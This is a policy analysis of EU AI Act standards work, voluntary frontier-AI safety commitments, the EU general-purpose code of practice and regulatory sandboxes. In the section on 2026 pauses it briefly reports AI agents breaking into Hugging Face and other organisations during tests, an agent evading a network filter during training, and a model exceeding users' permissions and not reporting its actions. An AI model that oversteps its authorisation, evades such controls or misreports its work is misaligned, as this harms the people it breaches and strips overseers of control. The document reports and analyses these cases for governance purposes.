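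The Commission issued its original request for standards in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. This was more than a year before the Act became law. The standards were due by 30 April 2025 and were to cover ten areas: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

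The February 2025 review found the drafts were still some way from usable. The Commission's reviewers criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. The April deadline passed, and later that year the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that JTC 21 was to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive those drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the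 next version.

Flaws spotted at the enquiry stage would therefore not be corrected until a second edition, by which time providers could already be relying on the first. The boards defended the decision as a balance between speed and inclusiveness, saying that the enquiry remained open to everybody and that the measure was temporary. Even so, the new target was the fourth quarter of 2026, after the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August.

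Only one standard has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and confirms that it was the first reference for the AI Act. That left nine of the ten areas without a harmonised standard, although the number of missing documents may differ because one document can cover several areas.

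The Commission has since proposed to speed up European standards work in general. Its draft Standardisation Regulation of 6 October 2026 would cut the average time to produce a standard from about six years to four, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). It would also allow more use of alternative specifications and make some standards free to read. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. Four years from May 2023 is May 2027, so even at that pace the AI standards would have missed the Act's original start date.

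### What EN 18286 demands

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should build and maintain a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life, in any sector.

The content of EN 18286 follows Article 17 of the Act. A provider needs a strategy for complying with the law, including a way to handle changes to a system after it has gone on sale. It also needs procedures for design, for tests before, during and after development, and for collecting and managing data. It must manage risks, monitor the system in use, report serious incidents, keep records and set out which managers and staff are responsible for each part. Like any harmonised AI standard, the standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the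 articles of the Act.

For the company whose software ranks applicants, this would mean deciding before release who has to approve the product and what test results they need to see. After release, the company would have to collect complaints from employers and applicants. If it retrained the software on new data, it would need a procedure for deciding whether the change was large enough to require a new assessment.

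The Commission had considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but rejected it because its management system and the one the AI Act requires differed fundamentally in their purpose and in what they meant by "risk". ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and still manage the second badly. An auditor who uses EN 18286 should have a stronger basis for objecting, because the law sets the aims that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the company to choose.

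That advantage is incomplete while the other standards are missing. EN 18286 requires a procedure for making sure that a system is accurate enough and that people can oversee it, but it leaves the definitions of sufficient accuracy and oversight to the unfinished standards. The presumption of conformity also covers only Article 17, so a provider with an excellent quality management system still has to prove on its own that its product meets the technical requirements.

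ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work and helped to write EN 18286, expects the standard to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The standard will affect smaller companies less, because the amended Act lets small and medium-sized providers meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. Nobody yet knows whether EN 18286 will change how companies behave, because that duty does not apply until the end of 2027.

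### The postponement of 2026

On 19 November 2025, a month after the standards bodies set their new target, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The EU adopted the change as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
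| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In the regulation's recitals, EU legislators cite the late standards, the lack of common specifications and guidance, and the slowness of member states in setting up their authorities. The timeline supports this explanation. In August 2026 providers would have had to meet duties in ten areas with only one finished standard, which did not yet carry a presumption of conformity. Large companies could have hired lawyers and consultants to work out their own methods, but small ones would have struggled, so strict enforcement might have favoured the biggest firms without making their systems much safer.

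Legislators also made two choices that a government intent on attracting companies would have had little reason to make. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent. They also set new fixed dates for the duties to start, rejecting the Commission's original idea of linking the start to the availability of standards, which would have let a slow committee determine when the law applied.

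There is also substantial evidence of erosion. The delay was part of a package intended to reduce administrative burdens on European business, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Missing standards do not explain some of the other changes. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures that support such understanding. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where product laws already give enough protection to set aside some of the Act's requirements.

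A less visible effect of the delay is that more systems gain a lasting exemption. Systems already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as their design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to private employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Late standards justified giving providers more time, but they did not require a permanent exemption for products released in the meantime.

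Competition between jurisdictions to attract companies, as Delaware does with incorporation, explains little of the relief from these duties. The duties depend on where a product is sold, so American, Chinese and European sellers get the same relief, and no company gains by moving its headquarters. The pressure for relief probably came from companies already in Europe, which tend to sell more of their output there and so bear more of the law's cost than rivals with large markets elsewhere.

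The delay looks like realistic sequencing, though it was needed partly because the Commission was reluctant to use Article 41. The exemption is a real reduction in protection. A second postponement would be much harder to defend. The Commission now has until December 2027 to write common specifications for whatever is still missing, and the regulation calls on it to have support measures in place in time. The Commission must now also ask the standards organisations for further documents that combine the AI Act with the product laws. These are to build on the harmonised AI standards, most of which do not exist yet.

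Until the duties start, the expected fine for ignoring them is zero, whatever the maximum on paper.

### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, argues that the companies subject to these rules have too much say in writing them. It published a study of AI standard-setting in 2025 and then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the process was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

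The Commission disputes the imbalance. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It adds that drafting the standards requires industry expertise and that companies are their main users.

Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, and the group wants them to disclose such work. The platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the Commission says it holds no record of affiliations. Counting experts would also miss the difference in hours between company staff and civil society that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described.

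Public-interest groups have a real presence in standards work. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. Their yearly grants range from €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and cover standards work on all subjects, not only AI. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management standard, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation mostly follows the work from a distance. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process, and a shortage of specialised skills, still limit these groups' participation.

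### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory filed its complaint on 16 July 2025, and the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025). The dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In the James Elliott Construction case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In the Public.Resource.Org case of 2024, it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting of these standards should be open too.

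The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It argued that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from their documents. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude AI providers and their expertise.

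CEN and CENELEC answered separately, in an annex. Their rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, but they pointed to the public enquiry, a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts went beyond what was customary for other standards. The newsletter, which ETUC coordinates, states that all ongoing standardisation projects are confidential and refers readers to their national bodies for details.

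Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and the efforts to include more groups, but she was not satisfied about transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, which an Ombudsman can recommend and publicise but not compel (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

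The Commission's legal distinction is coherent, but it gives the public access to the text only after the chance to influence it has passed. Its argument about conflicts of interest is a strong reason not to copy the expert-group rules wholesale, but a weaker reason not to publish affiliations, which would exclude nobody and disclose nothing that CEN and CENELEC sell. The finished text is not free in practice either. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, offers the document for download after purchase.

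Secrecy also makes standards less useful against a race to the bottom, because a developer that does not know who drafted them cannot rule out that a rival wrote them in its own favour.

### Writing fundamental rights into a technical document

The AI Act protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, alongside health and safety. Fairness is as hard to standardise in the EU as in the international committees. In its checklist, the Commission asks standards writers for reproducible tests and adds to the difficulty by telling them not to interpret the law.

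If a standard allowed a system's wrongful rejection rates for qualified men and qualified women to differ by two percentage points, a tool that wrongly rejected 5% of the men and 7% of the women would pass, and anyone could repeat the test. But EU discrimination law has no such threshold. When a neutral method puts one group at a disadvantage, courts ask whether it serves a legitimate aim and whether a less harmful method was available. They might find the 7% rate unlawful if a similar tool achieved 5.5%, and accept a larger gap if no better tool existed. A committee that set the limit at two points would therefore be making a legal judgement, which its instructions forbid.

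The alternative is to standardise the procedure, as the international committees have mostly done. Each provider would choose its own limit and record its reasons, leaving authorities little to test except the paperwork. If the standard carried a presumption of conformity, that paperwork would also shift the burden of proof. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law, but she would first have to find out that the software had disadvantaged her.

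In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer federation BEUC recommends that EU law define areas where standards may not underpin legislation, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. It also wants laws to be specific enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. Legislators, who can be voted out and whose debates are public, would then make the value judgements.

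Legislators chose words like "appropriate" in the AI Act partly because no single figure suits both a hiring tool and a medical device. A workable division would have the standards committees specify what to measure and how to report it, while legislators or regulators set the limits for each use. Article 41 is a step in that direction, because it lets the Commission write the specification itself, and one of the grounds for doing so is that a standard deals inadequately with fundamental rights.

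## Company safety commitments and the EU code of practice

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover the training of frontier models, and frontier developers have worked mainly under voluntary commitments. Since 2023 they have made these commitments to the White House, to governments at a summit in Seoul, and in their own published safety policies. In 2025 the European Union added a code of practice backed by legal duties.

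### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

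Companies made eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and governments, and protect unreleased model weights (the trained numbers, which a thief could use to run the model). They also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems.

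The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could therefore match GPT-4 without promising anything about its new model. The September text corrected this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Neither version created a body to check compliance. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the pledges called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

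Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledges' own wording, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024. A company got the point only if this material showed that it had kept that part of the pledge. Two researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the pledges were vague.

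The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, at 92%, but half of them made no such models and received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, at 17%, and eleven scored zero.

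The results for information sharing are the most relevant to a race to the bottom. All 16 companies belonged to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven could show that a forum they belonged to passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government non-public information, in both cases by letting the institute test their models.

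These scores measure published evidence, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. Companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the researchers also gave credit for minimal steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

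The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the pledges. If so, much of the difference comes from which companies signed first.

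At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the UK AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

Outside checks like Wang and colleagues' depend on what companies publish, and some evidence suggests they now publish less. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic assessment, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added harder indicators and new companies, including xAI, so the fall overstates any change among previously assessed companies.

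### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were more precise than the White House pledges, which gave outsiders neither a deadline nor a rule for stopping. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

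The signatories were also more international. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Gulf, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, alongside the large American developers. By February 2025 four more companies had joined, bringing the total to 20. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed.

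METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve were Seoul signatories, so ten months after the deadline 60% of the signatories had kept the simplest part of their promise, which was to publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so those were not a result of it. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which suggests that setting a date and publicly naming the signatories had some effect.

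The remaining signatories faced no penalty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai still had not published a framework and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

A framework works through if-then commitments. The company names a capability, tests for it, and says which safeguards it will add if a model has it. Anthropic wrote the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger protection once a model might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it met this requirement by developing classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and that it switched on the full set of protections in May 2025. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and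 Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months.

This is a company's account of its own success. It is easy to confirm that both rivals published frameworks soon afterwards, but harder to know whether they would have done so anyway.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group best known for its 2023 call for a pause in AI development, publishes the most regular comparison of company practice. For the July 2026 edition, seven academics and advocates graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute then averaged their grades, with F as a fail.

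| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F |

Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower grade this time and one received a higher one. I would not read much into a one-step change such as OpenAI's, because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The panel also judged companies against an absolute standard that many people in the industry would consider too strict. The larger falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss.

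The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold, and that some had made those pledges depend on what competitors do. But over the same period, these four and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was starting to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

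### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new text provides that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

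OpenAI reasoned that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everybody and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. If anyone can get detailed help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, OpenAI stops few attacks by refusing to give the same help. That argument is sound when the two models are equally capable and equally easy to obtain, but weaker when the rival's model is somewhat worse, costs more or is available in fewer places. OpenAI itself would decide which case applied.

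The condition that OpenAI stay more careful than its rival also allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a model at 3. OpenAI could move to 4 and still meet the condition. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would set the level for the others. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is the best protection against this, because it would at least let critics and customers respond.

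Anthropic went further in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each, and committed it to pause if it could not provide them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

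An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model for safety. It applies this term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. There are two such cases:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the catastrophic risk. It will then delay until it matches their safeguards.

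The first case closely resembles a result in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The second resembles the version of the two-developer example in which a company is willing to be careful as long as its rival is, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. The policy contains no promise to delay when rivals are close and at least one is careless, which is the situation in a race to the bottom.

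Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do research at the frontier. Its capability thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that a model is safe, but passing them doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the top level as "currently not possible".

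Only some of these reasons involve competition, since ambiguous tests would be a problem even for a company with no rivals. But Anthropic's other statements gave competition a larger part. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one company's pause leaves the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". It had managed the 2025 protections alone at reasonable cost, so it was giving up a promise that it expected to become too expensive to keep.

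The change also damaged trust. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some no longer expected any developer to keep its safety promises. A withdrawn pledge also gives rivals less reason to trust any later pledge.

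Under version 3.0, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its progress against them. These measures give rivals and governments better information than they had before. But external review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. In February Anthropic said that none of its models required such a review yet.

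Anthropic later softened the change a little. Since April 2026 the policy has allowed for pauses outside the two cases, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. This gives some reassurance about its intentions, but an outside auditor could hardly ever find that the company had broken a promise to consider something.

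### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then held back more work than at any earlier time. OpenAI acted first. In August, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest cyber capability level in its framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). The framework requires safeguards during development at that level. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written threshold affecting what a developer did.

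Accidents prompted most of the other pauses. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). After its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

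OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. By mid-November OpenAI had resumed training after cutting its models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

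Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", meaning that the model sometimes did things users had not permitted, and at telling users what it had done. On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it claimed beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. Holding back GPT-6.1 therefore delayed OpenAI by less than two months.

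This case fits safety and commercial motives equally well, because a business does not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Askell and colleagues argued that buyers can seldom tell how safe a complex model is. Buyers can notice this fault, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a model gives a few malicious users useful help with a weapon, and the same commercial pressure would not have stopped the release of such a model.

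Governments also prompted some restraint. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. In an earlier directive, the government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted this latest delay, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic wanted to meet higher safety and security standards first, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. It had already found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing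 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors.

Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares, listed only eleven days earlier, still rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One rise in a new and volatile stock is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution.

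In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says a race to the top can counteract it. His main mechanism is recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in that practice. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down.

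thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic can lead the race to the top only by also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages rivals to do both. If the best practice in the industry is still inadequate, that is a poor bargain. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead the rivals who hear about it. Amodei concedes the first difficulty in part, since he accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

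The companies therefore did restrain themselves voluntarily, and in Anthropic's latest case this took time that the company could have used to compete. But the companies decided when each pause began and ended, and in most cases they acted after something had already gone wrong.

### The EU code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

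As with high-risk systems, the Act leaves out the detail. Independent experts supplied it in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, after consulting hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties, although the code does not carry the presumption of conformity that such a standard would. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has the same duties and must convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

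The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. For a new frontier model it works roughly as follows:

1. The company writes a safety framework, with risk levels defined by what a model can do, and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
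3. It tests the model for each of them, normally with independent outside evaluators. It may do without them if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it is. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.
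5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. Afterwards it monitors the model and reports serious incidents within set deadlines.

Step 4 is close to the promise that Anthropic withdrew in 2026, and Anthropic signed the code. The company may no longer commit to a unilateral pause in its own policy, but any model it sells in Europe still has to pass this step, whatever its rivals do. However, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a lenient company could pass almost any model unless the AI Office objected. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a European regulator would mainly examine that document rather than the voluntary policy that attracted so much criticism.

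The Commission's initial list had about two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

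Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by Article 55, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found its framework more detailed in 2026 than before. xAI signed the safety chapter, yet the same reviewers found that its framework did not link crossing a threshold to any decision about release. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to its practice, at least before enforcement began.

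### Enforcement, and what the law adds to a promise

The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider, up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems (3% of turnover for a large company). When it sets the amount, it must take commitments under the code into account. Before any fine, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Because of that procedure, a few months is too short to show how strict the Commission will be.

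The fine may be too small to deter companies, since 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If a company thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most 1.5% of turnover, so cutting corners is still profitable whenever an earlier release would bring in more profit than that. The power to remove a model from the European market is a stronger deterrent, because the loss would grow with the model's success. But removal would also hurt European businesses that use the model, which may make the Commission reluctant to order it.

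| | White House pledges | Seoul commitments | Company frameworks | EU code with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | 16 signatories | 20 signatories | The company that wrote it | Every provider selling in the EU, whether or not it signs the code |
| What is required | Eight broad promises | Thresholds and a published framework | Safeguards the company chooses and can rewrite | Risk assessment, safeguards and reports to the AI Office |
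| Who checks | Outside researchers, from public documents | Outside researchers, from public documents | Mainly the company, with some outside review | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |
| What a breach costs | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation, and the trust of staff | A fine, or removal from the EU market |

When a rival cuts corners, a voluntary pledge becomes more expensive to keep and easier to abandon, as the clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show. A legal duty still applies whatever the rival does, and a developer that complies has a reason to report the rival to the regulator. In the two-developer example, under the law, A can assume that B faces the same fine, provided both sell in Europe.

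There is still little evidence that this has changed behaviour. Five large developers expanded their frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, as they would if the law were working, but longer frameworks do not prove that developers test more carefully. Signatories of the code score slightly higher than others for transparency, according to Exame, but more open companies may simply have been more willing to sign, as with the first signatories of the White House pledges.

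The law's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the European market, which leaves a gap before release. Two of the worst incidents of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face and an agent's evasion of OpenAI's network filter, happened during testing or training. The code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's development, which fills some of this gap for models they intend to sell in Europe. A developer that uses a powerful model mainly for its own research in the United States may owe the AI Office much less. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November included risk assessments before a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys it internally, even if it never sells the model.

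## Supervised sandboxes in British finance and Spanish AI

A regulatory sandbox involves the regulator while a company is still testing a product, before it reaches the market. The name comes from computing, where a sandbox is a closed environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement rather than a technical barrier, and real customers may be using the product during the test.

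### From application to exit report

Take the company whose software ranks job applicants, and suppose it cannot tell how much human oversight the law requires. Sandboxes differ in detail, but it would usually go through four steps:

1. The company applies. It explains what is new about the software and which legal question it needs help with, and the authority chooses among applicants by published criteria.
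2. The two sides agree a plan that sets the aims, the duration, the safeguards and the grounds for stopping. The company might rank 500 applicants for two employers over three months, with a recruiter reviewing every rejection.
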